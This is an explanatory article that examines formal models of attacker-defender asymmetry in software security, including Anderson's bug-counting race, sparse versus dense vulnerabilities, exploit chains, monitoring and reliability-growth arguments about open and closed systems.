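# Attacker-defender asymmetry models in software security

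## What the asymmetry claim says and what a model of it needs

Attacker-defender asymmetry in software security is the idea that an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system, while its defenders have to find and fix every one. The security engineer Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, thinks it may be the field's most repeated truism. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes attackers as looking for "one chink in the armor" in its 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered*. The Cambridge computer scientist Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), compared the situation to the Wild West, where the men in black hats can strike anywhere and the men in white hats have to defend everywhere.

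The truth of the asymmetry claim affects whether a company should publish its source code or pay outsiders to look for flaws, and even whether fixing one more flaw makes anybody safer. Researchers have tried to settle such questions with formal models, which turn the claim into explicit assumptions and arithmetic. But the claim has at least three meanings, and each needs a different argument.

### Three meanings of the claim

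The simplest meaning of the asymmetry claim is logical. A security guarantee covers every case. It might state, for example, that no input will let an outsider read certain files. A single input that does so refutes the guarantee, however many others fail. In this sense the claim is true by definition, even for a system that would take a thousand years to break into.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) adds a reason to expect that the counterexample exists. It argues that some flaw will slip past whatever tools and processes defenders use. Part of the difficulty is that a proof about software rests on assumptions about the hardware it runs on. In 2023 a researcher disclosed a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that leaked data between programs that should have been isolated from each other, and no proof about the programs themselves would have ruled it out. Defenders can still improve, and the practical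 advice is to study each flaw that gets through and fix the tools or processes that missed it.

Gaynor objects to what people infer from the logical version. Every sizeable system has flaws, so if a single flaw makes a system insecure, every sizeable system is insecure, and the word "insecure" no longer distinguishes a well-defended system from a poorly defended one.

In its statistical sense, the asymmetry claim is that a small search for flaws can succeed even when a much larger search is trying to find them first. To stop an attack, the defender has to find the attacker's particular flaw, and in a big enough pool two searchers mostly find different ones. Suppose defenders have fixed nine in ten of a program's flaws, and an attacker has independently collected seven from the original pool. Each of the seven has a one-in-ten chance of having escaped the defenders, so the chance that at least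 one still works is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Anderson made the same kind of argument with an imaginary million-bug operating system. Unlike the logical version, this claim can be false, either because the flaws are few or because both sides tend to find the same ones.

The asymmetry claim also depends on one flaw being enough. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, a sealed-off process with few privileges, so attackers try to combine a bug in the code that draws the page with another bug in the sandbox. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* uses the name "OR-of-ANDs" for this sort of structure, where every step along a path must work but any one path is enough. If there are 100 independent paths and each gives the attacker a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. If each path instead requires two independent steps, each with a 1% chance,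 the total drops to about 1%. Real layers of defence are seldom that independent, so a second layer usually helps less than this.

The asymmetry can also be economic, meaning that attacking costs less than defending. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual reasons: repairs cost more than attacks and take longer to roll out, attackers can fail and try again, and defenders have to keep the system running throughout. The cryptographer Schneier adds in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that an attacker can spread the cost of one discovery over many targets.

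Attacks can still be expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2024 price list on which the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an unpatched way into an iPhone. An attacker also cares how the cost of an attack compares with the value of what it yields, not with the cost of defence. Attack can therefore be far cheaper than defence and still not be worthwhile, which Gaynor would count as a win for the defender. Storing passwords in scrambled form helps by making the stolen data less valuable. Monitoring can even reverse the slogan, because an intruder who needs to stay hidden must avoid every mistake.

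People who repeat the slogan often switch between these meanings. The certainty of the logical one then makes the other two seem certain too, although they are claims about the world and need evidence.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break a system's security policy, the rules about who may do what. A recent one in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of websites, went through every stage a vulnerability can, but not in the order a diagram would suggest.

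PHP caps the memory that a single request to a website may use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit the cap at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid, corrupting memory. Under the right conditions, someone without an account could then run code on the server. Programmers introduced the flaw through an ordinary mistake, writing code that works for nearly every request but fails on a rare one.

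Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces the history of a PHP flaw to an outside security audit in 2024. Usually whoever finds a flaw reports it to the maintainers, who have to decide whether it is real. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that PHP's security team doesn't give a verdict on a report until one of its members has read it and tried to reproduce the flaw.

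But knowing about a flaw does not remove it. PHP's engineers disagreed about the remedy. Some fixes threatened to break existing programs or create a new way to knock sites offline, and others required changes to so many third-party extensions that coordinating them looked impossible. Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to run code, the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy, and work stalled and restarted over months. Pesoli and colleagues call a vulnerability "accepted" if the maintainers agree that it is a genuine security issue, and "exploitable" if it also has a credible route of attack. PHP's engineers knew of no such route, and the flaw drew serious attention only in August 2026, after a review by AI companies.

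On October 21 the project released a patch, a code change meant to remove a vulnerability, for four versions of PHP. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, as CVE-2026-109618.

Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell, the nickname for this flaw and a related one fixed in the same release, days before the patches came out. An exploit is an input or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. Strictly, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainer has not yet had a chance to fix, but many people use the word for any flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is out. PHP2Shell fits the loose sense but may not fit the strict one, because PHP's engineers had long been arguing about one of the two flaws.

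A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it shows attackers where to look. An article in the programming magazine ACM Queue describes a race that starts when a patch is released, because anyone who has both the broken code and the fix has a detailed blueprint for an exploit. Mass attacks on PHP servers began shortly after the patches came out, and many servers were running outdated versions. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, including a gap that the first fix had left.

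Attackers exploit few vulnerabilities. By July 2026, they had exploited only about 1% of those AI had discovered, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

A target's attack surface is all the inputs and interfaces through which someone can attack it. For PHP that includes whatever a website accepts from the internet, and for a language model it includes almost any text, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). An open system is one that outsiders can easily inspect. PHP is open because anyone can read its source code. A closed system is harder to inspect, but the difference is one of degree. The ACM Queue article points out that tools that compare two compiled versions of a program let attackers work backwards from a closed-source patch almost as easily as from an open-source one.

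### What a model has to specify

A model of attack and defence has to take a position on five things. Leaving one out amounts to assuming an answer.

1. How many flaws exist, and how hard each one is to find. Mozilla, having fixed 271 flaws that an AI model found for a single Firefox release, believes that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. The difficulty of each flaw matters as much as the total. HackerNoon's *Why Product Security is Hard* describes a trial at Facebook in which ten security firms audited the same code. All ten found the same shallow bugs, about half of the total, while the rest differed from firm to firm and included one that Facebook's own team had missed. A model in which every flaw is equally hard to find can't reproduce that pattern.

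2. How each side searches. This covers search effort (the hours, tests or money a party spends looking) and also the tools, the access to source code and the choice of where to look. Mozilla argues that a gap between what machines can find and what people can find favours the attacker, who can put months of expert labour into a single bug. Some modellers deliberately remove such differences. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), which uses game theory to compare open and closed systems, makes good and bad searchers alike in everything except what they are after, and concedes that other differences could strengthen or weaken its results. The well-known argument that openness helps both sides equally also leans on assumptions about search.

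3. Whether finding leads to removal. It is convenient to treat discovery and repair as one event, and the PHP case shows how far apart they can be. Pesoli and colleagues split the work into generating candidate reports, validating them, proving their impact, preparing a fix, and getting maintainers to review and ship it. If one candidate in twenty is genuine, each genuine finding carries the cost of generating and checking twenty. They expect cheap AI-generated reports to move the bottleneck to the maintainers. Even a prompt repair may change little: Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, recount a dispute over whether removing one flaw from a program that has a great many makes an attacker's next discovery any less likely.

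4. Whether new flaws arrive. A fixed program can only get cleaner as people repair it, provided that the repairs are sound. Most programs keep changing. Schneier lists the quality of AI-written code among the great unknowns, and Mozilla, for all its optimism, allows that such code could add complex bugs as fast as better tools remove them.

5. What each side gains or loses. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have just found an exploit for Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans. Keeping quiet would open up 500 million Europeans and Japanese to the agency's operations, and the agency would get credit for the successful ones. A model that assumes every government finder reports what it finds has already settled this case, perhaps wrongly.

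These choices interact, sometimes in ways that are hard to guess. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assigns explicit rates to attack growth, vulnerability discovery and patching. In its worked example, attacks grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and effective patching at 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the attack growth rate, and the expected number of exploits over all time is 34. When both sides double their capability, patching rises to 1.20, but discovery rises to 0.50 while attack growth rises to 0.55, and the expected number of exploits has no upper limit. The equal improvement favors attackers purely because of how capability affects each rate.

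Theory, experiments and records can each check a different part of a model. A proof establishes what follows from the model's assumptions, but cannot establish that they fit any real system. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot insist that a model must be judged by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions sound. Controlled experiments fix the target and the rules, so researchers can trace a difference in results to its cause, but the conditions are somewhat artificial. In *Cybersecurity AI*, for instance, AI agents attacked and defended systems about equally well in a live hacking contest, but this may not hold for a hospital running old software it can't easily update. CVE records and other records of deployed systems cover real flaws, but only those that somebody found and disclosed. A program with many such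 records may have many flaws, or many people may have looked for them. Definitions are also a problem. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment found that many terms in models of vulnerability discovery had no agreed meaning, so researchers did not always apply the models as intended.

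## Models that count flaws

The simplest models of the asymmetry represent a program as a set of hidden flaws and calculate how quickly attackers and defenders find them. The best known is Anderson's example of an operating system with a million bugs.

### Anderson's race

Anderson supposes that a product like Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time to failure of 1,000,000,000 hours, so a tester would need that long on average to find any particular bug. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of people with PhDs, the commercial evaluation labs and whatever allied governments find. Anderson estimates that these resources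 give Brian the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

Anderson writes that after a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is 10%.

Anderson's two figures for Brian don't follow from the inputs. If there are a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find, a tester finds a bug about every 1,000 hours. At that rate Paddy finds one bug a year, as Anderson says, but Brian finds about 10,000, not 100,000, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is about 1%. Anderson's figures would be roughly right if Brian had 100 million hours a year. Anderson also says that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but on the stated inputs the chance is only about 9.5%. By then Paddy will have found around ten bugs, and there is a 37% chance that Brian has found none of them.

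So the slip makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. He concluded that "Paddy has thermodynamics on his side", and that even an attacker with modest means can break any large, complex system that has enough different bugs.

### The general case

Suppose a program has N flaws, and an hour of searching has a small probability e of finding any particular flaw. In Anderson's example, e is one in a billion. The probability that the defender misses a given flaw in D hours of searching is about exp(−eD). If the defender fixes every flaw found, about N exp(−eD) flaws remain.

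An attacker now searches for a hours. The chance of finding any particular flaw in that time is 1 − exp(−ea), so the attacker can expect to find N(1 − exp(−ea)) exp(−eD) of the flaws that remain. When a searcher expects to find m things that turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − exp(−m). Hence:

Attacker's chance of success = 1 − exp(−N(1 − exp(−ea)) exp(−eD))

Without Brian, Paddy has a 63.2% chance of finding a usable bug in a year. If Brian tests for a full year first, Paddy's chance is 62.8%.

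A small program can take far less work to defend than Anderson's product, where defence looks hopeless. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an hour of searching has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any given one. If nobody defends it, an attacker with 1,000 hours has a 61% chance of success, almost the same as against Anderson's product. Cutting that chance to 1% takes the defender about 45,500 hours, or roughly 23 years of one person's work. For Anderson's product, the same target takes 4.6 billion hours, or 460 years of work by Brian's whole operation.

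In both programs the attacker needs one flaw and the defender has to deal with all of them, so that rule can't explain why one defence takes 100,000 times as much effort as the other. The table separates the two factors that differ and gives the attacker 1,000 hours in every row.

| Number of flaws | Chance of finding a given flaw in one hour | Attacker's chance with no defence | Defender's hours to cut it to 1% |
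|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 45,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | nearly 100% | 161,000 |
| 10 | 1 in a billion | 0.001% | none |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 63% | 4.6 billion |

A million easily found flaws require only about three and a half times as much searching from the defender as ten do, because each hour of searching finds many of them. Ten flaws that are very hard to find need no defence against this attacker. Defence becomes difficult when there are many flaws and each is hard to find. The attacker can use any of them, so the large number helps, but the defender has to find the same flaw the attacker found, which is nearly impossible.

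Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100 volunteers to find one a year, which is still a hundredth of Brian's effort. Second, one fix might remove many bugs. If half of them are stack overflows, a common memory error, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might get rid of them all. By the formula, Brian would need 69 years to halve the number of bugs through testing. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs, since it would have fewer flaws and each would be easier to find. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it makes applications harder to write and software vendors want to attract developers.

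The formula assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. In practice, testers remove the easy ones early and then slow down, which reliability-growth models take into account. The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. This matters because Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws the attacker has found minus those the defender has also found, so its size depends on how much their findings overlap. Attackers can reduce the overlap by searching the parts of open source programs that get little fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs), which public reports reveal for many programs. On the other hand, Chauvin expects two sides that run the same AI model over the same code to find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

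### Sparse or dense

The number of flaws in real programs became a policy question in 2014, during a debate over whether the US government should report vulnerabilities or hoard them for its own attacks. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier (2014) thought the answer depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, fixing the ones that defenders find leaves few for attackers, and may even disable an exploit that the Chinese government already has. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find does little to slow attackers.

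In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat hacking conference, the security researcher Geer (2014) called the second possibility "dense" and explained that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. Likewise, under the counting formula, removing one of the small program's ten flaws lowers the attacker's chance from 61.4% to 57.5%, but removing one of Anderson's million lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

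Geer believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market. Under this plan, the government would offer ten times any competing bid, then publish everything it bought. This would draw more people into the search and make other countries' stockpiles worthless. If vulnerabilities turned out to be plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and for the software companies making the repairs. Geer also worried about web applications so large that only a machine could have written them. Their flaws would be machine-made too, and Geer could not say whether this would make vulnerabilities scarcer or more plentiful.

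Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but still mostly favored fixing them, because some are easier to find than others and people keep finding the same ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. One case can't establish how often this happens, and measured rates of rediscovery vary. But it does show that a large supply of flaws doesn't by itself make fixing them pointless. If attackers and defenders both tend to find the easy flaws, defenders will tend to fix the ones attackers are likely to find.

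Another answer is that flaws can be sparse or dense depending on the target. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse within a single heavily studied product such as Chrome or OpenSSL, but that the world has so much software, and produces more so quickly, that fixing bugs in random devices doesn't noticeably reduce the total. This seems right, and it explains some of the disagreement, since a spy who has to get into one particular phone is limited to that phone's flaws, while a criminal who will take any victim can look for flaws in everyone's phones.

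In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the halting problem that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it. A tool that could identify every insecure state of every program would have to solve this problem, so no such tool can exist. Spring would rather see money go into quick patching and resilient systems than into hunting down the last flaws.

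That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The absence of a tool that works on every program doesn't show that any particular program has many flaws. Even infinitely many flaws need not be dense in Geer's sense. If each flaw in a program were half as easy to find as the one before, fixing the ten easiest would make an attacker take about a thousand times as long to find one, although infinitely many would remain.

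The same objection applies to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026). Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos built a 622-line program that writes a new module with five flaws every time it runs. It starts with 11 flaws and has 11 + 5k after k runs, so on an idealised computer the number has no limit. They say that this resolves the debate over whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. The program proves that software with infinitely many vulnerabilities can exist, but it is poor evidence about browsers because it was designed to produce flaws. Deleting the code that writes the modules would also stop new flaws from being added.

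AI searches have made the question more urgent but have not answered it. Mozilla takes its 271 Firefox fixes as a sign that the end of the flaws is in sight, but a team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, then 600, then 1,000 as it improved its AI tools, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026). Chauvin guesses that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Whether that is enough depends on how many flaws an attacker can find. If defenders have removed three quarters of the flaws, an attacker who could have expected to find one flaw in the original program still has a 22% chance of finding one that remains, and an attacker who could have expected to find ten has a 92% chance.

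The formula does support one part of Mozilla's optimism. Making flaws easier to find can favour the defender, even if both sides benefit. If every hour of searching is a thousand times as productive for both Paddy and Brian, Paddy is practically certain to succeed when Brian does nothing. But if Brian does his year of testing first, Paddy's chance falls to about 4%. At the original rate, the same year of testing hardly reduced it. To get this result, somebody would have to fix nearly a million bugs, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would be throwing Brian's emails away long before then.

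### When one flaw is not enough

In all of these calculations, the attacker succeeds by finding a single flaw. Gaynor objects that defenders can make an attack cost more than it is worth without removing any vulnerabilities. They can make stolen data less valuable, watch for intruders, split a program into parts with few privileges, or add protections that make flaws harder to exploit. None of these measures would help if a defender's only job were to eliminate flaws.

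If Paddy's time costs $100 an hour, finding a bug costs him about $100,000. Brian could double that cost by halving the pool of bugs, but this would take him 69 years. A sandbox would also double it, by requiring Paddy to find a second bug of a different kind, and a team of engineers might build one in a few years.

In a 2012 contest, a hacker known as Pinkie Pie needed six bugs to take over a computer through Chrome, according to the Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012). Chrome sometimes loads a page before the user visits it, and the first bug let such a page start a type of plug-in that Chrome normally allowed only for installed extensions. The plug-in could send commands to the process that handles graphics, where an arithmetic error let Pinkie Pie run code. That process was also sandboxed, though less tightly. Two more bugs let him impersonate the page that manages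 Chrome's extensions, and another two let him install, without prompting the user, a plug-in of his own that ran outside the sandbox. A rival entry used about ten bugs. Gough's *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* describes a real attack that chained two logic errors to escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows.

Suppose an attack needs one flaw from each of k layers, and each layer has an independent pool of flaws. If the attacker's chance of finding a flaw in one layer is p, the chance of finding one in every layer is pᵏ. If Paddy spends 1,000 hours on each layer, with a 63% chance of success in each, the chance of succeeding in all of them is 40% for two layers, 25% for three and 6% for six.

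A patient attacker can undo these large reductions. Each flaw takes Paddy an average of 1,000 hours to find, so six take an average of 6,000, which is a lot for someone working in his spare time but very little for an intelligence agency. Most of the benefit of a second layer comes from having it at all, and it saves Brian little testing. To hold Paddy to a 1% chance overall, each of two layers only has to stop him nine times out of ten, but this takes 2.25 billion hours of testing per layer. The total is 4.5 billion hours, compared with 4.6 billion for one layer.

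The multiplication also requires the layers to fail independently. Reliability research in the 1980s showed that engineers can't assume this even of two versions of a program written by separate teams. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply this reasoning to security, where people had often argued that duplicating a defence is useless against a systematic attack. If an attacker can break each of two layers 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when the layers are independent, but about 5% of the time when half of each layer's failures come from a shared component. In a later paper for the Hoover Institution, Geer concludes that backups stop a failure from spreading only if they work by different mechanisms.

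AI has started to lower the price of exploit chains. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned by the model's ability to assemble pieces into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues also ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would find it, so the total is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. A sandbox still forces the attacker to find an extra flaw, but if that flaw costs thousands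 of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands, the sandbox will no longer deter attacks on some of the more valuable targets it used to protect.

### Attackers who must avoid every alarm

Monitoring reverses the slogan, because a defender needs only one sign of an intruder to start a response. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) adds that this effect grows with the size of the break-in, since every extra machine the intruder touches leaves more signs.

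How much it helps a defender to need only one alarm, as the reversed slogan has it, depends on how likely each of the intruder's steps is to raise one. If an intruder takes 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. After 50 steps it is 8%. But if the chance of an alarm is only 0.1% per step, the intruder gets through 20 steps unnoticed 98% of the time. Needing only one alarm helps little if the defender can't see most of what happens, and Bejtlich concedes that security teams often can't, because other departments own the computers.

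Detection can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Hoepman's *The Weakest Link Fallacy* gives the example of smart cards that hold electronic cash. A thief who breaks a card's protection can add money to it, but software that tracks every transaction will detect that the balance is wrong. The operator can then block the card at every reader, so the thief has only a short time to spend the money. This works well for cash because each theft is small and the thief has to keep coming back. It would help Brian much less, since Paddy needs to copy the list of informers only once.

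Gaynor accepts that reasoning about costs can mislead defenders. A defender who overrates the alarms, or underrates how badly somebody wants the data, can calculate carefully and still conclude that a vulnerable system is safe. Developers in particular tend to overestimate how much trouble their protections will give an attacker, so Gaynor wants them to hire people to attack the system and measure how hard it is.

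## Reliability growth and the argument that openness helps both sides equally

Unlike the flaws in the counting formula, flaws in real programs can take anywhere from minutes to thousands of years to find. The failure rate, the chance that the next test or hour of use triggers a remaining flaw, therefore drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Engineers call this decline reliability growth. In 2002, Anderson used reliability growth models to argue that making a system easier to inspect helps attackers and defenders by the same factor.

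### How unequal flaws are

The classic measurements come from Edward Adams, who analysed the design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints his estimates for nine products, with faults grouped by the average time each takes to cause a failure. A fault in the most troublesome class causes a failure about every 19 months of use, while one in the least troublesome class takes about 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the least troublesome class, and only about 1% or fewer were in the most troublesome.

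For the first product in the table, these shares imply that the rarest third of the faults cause less than 1% of the failures, while the most troublesome 0.7% cause more than 40%. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concludes from Adams's work that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. This mistakes a third of the faults for a third of the failures. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but it is still one of the few public data sets that record how much customers used the software. IBM knew this because it charged for machine time.

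In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson credits Adams with first observing a rule of thumb that a large system needs at least T hours of testing to reach a mean time to failure of T hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did this kind of calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight requires a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Fixing flaws during testing doesn't shorten it enough to help. In one experimental program, each flaw was about four times as rare as the one before. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 flaws, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

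Testers need at least T hours, and often more. Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system whose total test time grew by a factor of 11.7 while its mean time to failure grew by a factor of only 3.65.

Anderson points out that the same models apply to security if there are enough flaws for statistical analysis and everyone defines a flaw the same way. If only breaches of the security policy count as failures, the mean time to failure is the time an attacker can expect to search before finding a way in.

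### The 1/t law

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a limit on the failure rate that can be calculated without knowing how hard the flaws are to find. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets out the argument, which considers one flaw at a time.

Suppose a flaw causes failures at a rate of r per hour. It survives T hours of testing with probability exp(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is r × exp(−rT). A flaw with a high rate is almost certainly gone by then, and one with a low rate contributes little even if it remains. The worst case is r = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T. A program that started with N flaws therefore has an expected failure rate of at most about 0.37N/T.

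For a program with 100 vulnerabilities and 10,000 hours of testing, the limit is one failure every 272 hours if maintainers fix each flaw the first time it causes a failure. If they wait for d failures, the limit is d times as high. Anderson reports that IBM fixed operating-system bugs the eighth time customers reported them, which would raise the limit to one failure every 34 hours.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, reached a similar limit by borrowing from thermodynamics, then tried to show that large programs stay close to it. The derivation of the limit is short:

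1. Let N be the number of flaws left after t tests, and E the chance that the next test fails. If somebody removes each flaw as soon as it causes a failure, flaws disappear at the rate at which tests fail: dN = −E dt.
2. Define S = N + Et, which plays the part of entropy. When t grows slightly, S changes by dN + E dt + t dE. The first two terms cancel, which leaves t dE. Because E only ever falls, S falls too.
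3. At the start t is zero and S equals N₀, the original number of flaws. S can't rise above that, so Et is at most N₀ − N, the number of flaws removed so far.
4. Et therefore has some maximum k, smaller than N₀, and E ≤ k/t.

If a failure rate only falls, its current value can't be higher than its average so far, which is the number of flaws removed divided by the number of tests.

Brady and colleagues argue that E follows a 1/t law, E ≈ k/t, whenever N₀ ≪ t ≪ W₀, where W₀ is the number of possible inputs. In this range, testers have run many more tests than there were flaws but have tried only a tiny fraction of the inputs. Et is zero before testing starts and again once testers have tried every input. Brady and colleagues reason that, in between, Et can't keep growing as a power of t because it has a fixed maximum, and any part of it that shrinks quickly soon stops mattering. What remains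 is roughly constant, which gives the 1/t law.

The assumptions rigorously imply the limit but not the approximation, because a quantity with a maximum can still grow for a very long time. In Anderson's million-flaw product, Et rises almost in proportion to t until testing approaches a billion hours, including over a range where it should be constant under the approximation.

The 1/t law also requires flaws to be spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in testing then removes the same number of flaws. Brady and colleagues reported that Adams's data fit this pattern well. The fit is good for the rarer flaws, but among the more common ones the number roughly triples with each tenfold drop in frequency, so the failure rate falls more slowly than 1/t while testers are still removing them.

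### Why the two effects cancel

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson applied the 1/t law to the dispute over publishing source code. He argued that the difference between open and closed systems can even be legal, since a ban on reporting defects can work much like a tamper-proof case.

Suppose an open system has a failure rate of k/t after t hours of testing. Now close it, so that every flaw becomes L times harder for everyone to find. The same t hours of testing do only the work of t/L hours, and they leave a program in which somebody with open access would find flaws at a rate of k ÷ (t/L), or Lk/t. But the attackers have no open access either, and they search L times more slowly. They find flaws at a rate of Lk/t ÷ L, which is k/t again. (Anderson's main text writes the failure rate as a sum of the flaws' chances of survival, which is really the expected number of flaws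 left. The appendix weights each flaw by its rate, as the argument requires.)

This example uses L = 5, the top of the range Anderson cites for mature systems, and k = 1, which makes the mean time to failure equal to the testing time. After 10,000 hours of open testing, an attacker who searches for 100 hours has about a 1% chance of finding a flaw. If the system is closed, 10,000 hours of testing are equivalent to only 2,000 hours of open testing, so an attacker with the source code would find a flaw every 2,000 hours on average. Without the source code, the search takes five times as long, or 10,000 hours per flaw, so the chance of finding one in 100 hours is again about 1%.

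The closed program still contains more flaws, because testers take 50 minutes to find a bug they could have found in 10 with the source code. Anderson sees a possible reason for a vendor to keep the code closed, since opening it to testers would mean paying staff to fix many more bugs for the same failure rate.

Anderson states four conditions for the theorem: there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent and identically distributed, testers find them at random, and each flaw is fixed as soon as it is found.

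Anderson argued that the equivalence of open and closed systems is useful for locating the differences that matter in a particular case, and rejected some readers' conclusion that open systems are no better than closed ones. He compared the theorem to the revenue equivalence theorem in economics, by which any well-behaved auction raises the same money under ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile phone spectrum raised huge sums in Britain and Denmark but very little in the Netherlands and Austria, and the revenue theorem helped economists work out why. The equivalence of open and closed systems also does not imply that attackers and defenders are evenly matched. With a hundredth of the testing, the attacker in the example above would have had a chance of about 50% in both open and closed systems.

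### What the cancellation depends on

The 1/t law is one case of a more general pattern. Suppose the failure rate of an open system falls as 1/tᵍ, where the exponent g describes how much testing helps. If g is 0, testing makes no difference, and if g is 1, doubling the testing halves the failure rate.

Closing the system still slows attackers by a factor of L and reduces t hours of testing to the equivalent of t/L. Less testing multiplies the failure rate by Lᵍ, and the slower search divides it by L. Opening the system reverses both effects, so it multiplies the attackers' success rate by L to the power (1 − g). Attackers gain from openness when g is below 1, because their faster search outweighs the removal of extra flaws by testers, and defenders gain when g is above 1.

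| Exponent g | Effect of opening on attackers' success rate, if L = 5 | Where such a value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 5 times as high | Anderson's million-flaw product, for decades |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as high | Adams's first product, between 100 and 1,000 months of use |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times as high | The same product, between 1,000 and 10,000 months |
| 1 | No change | The 1/t law |
| 2 | One fifth as high | A program that is running out of flaws |

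The two IBM values come from applying the survival formula to Adams's fault classes and assuming that IBM fixed every fault at its first failure. Littlewood's command and control system also gives about 0.5. Vulnerabilities may behave differently from these ordinary failures, but the data suggest that even heavily used software can fall short of the 1/t law. In that case, openness would give attackers a moderate advantage, though much less than the full factor of L.

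Openness would not help both sides equally in Anderson's million-flaw product, even though the product meets all four of the theorem's conditions. It has many flaws, they are independent and identical, and Brian finds them at random and fixes them at once. When all flaws are equally hard to find, g equals the hours of testing divided by the mean time to find one particular flaw. Here that mean time is a billion hours, so after Brian's first year, or ten million hours of testing, g is only 0.01. If opening the product made each flaw five times easier to find, Paddy's chance of finding an unfixed flaw after that year would rise from 63% to 99%.

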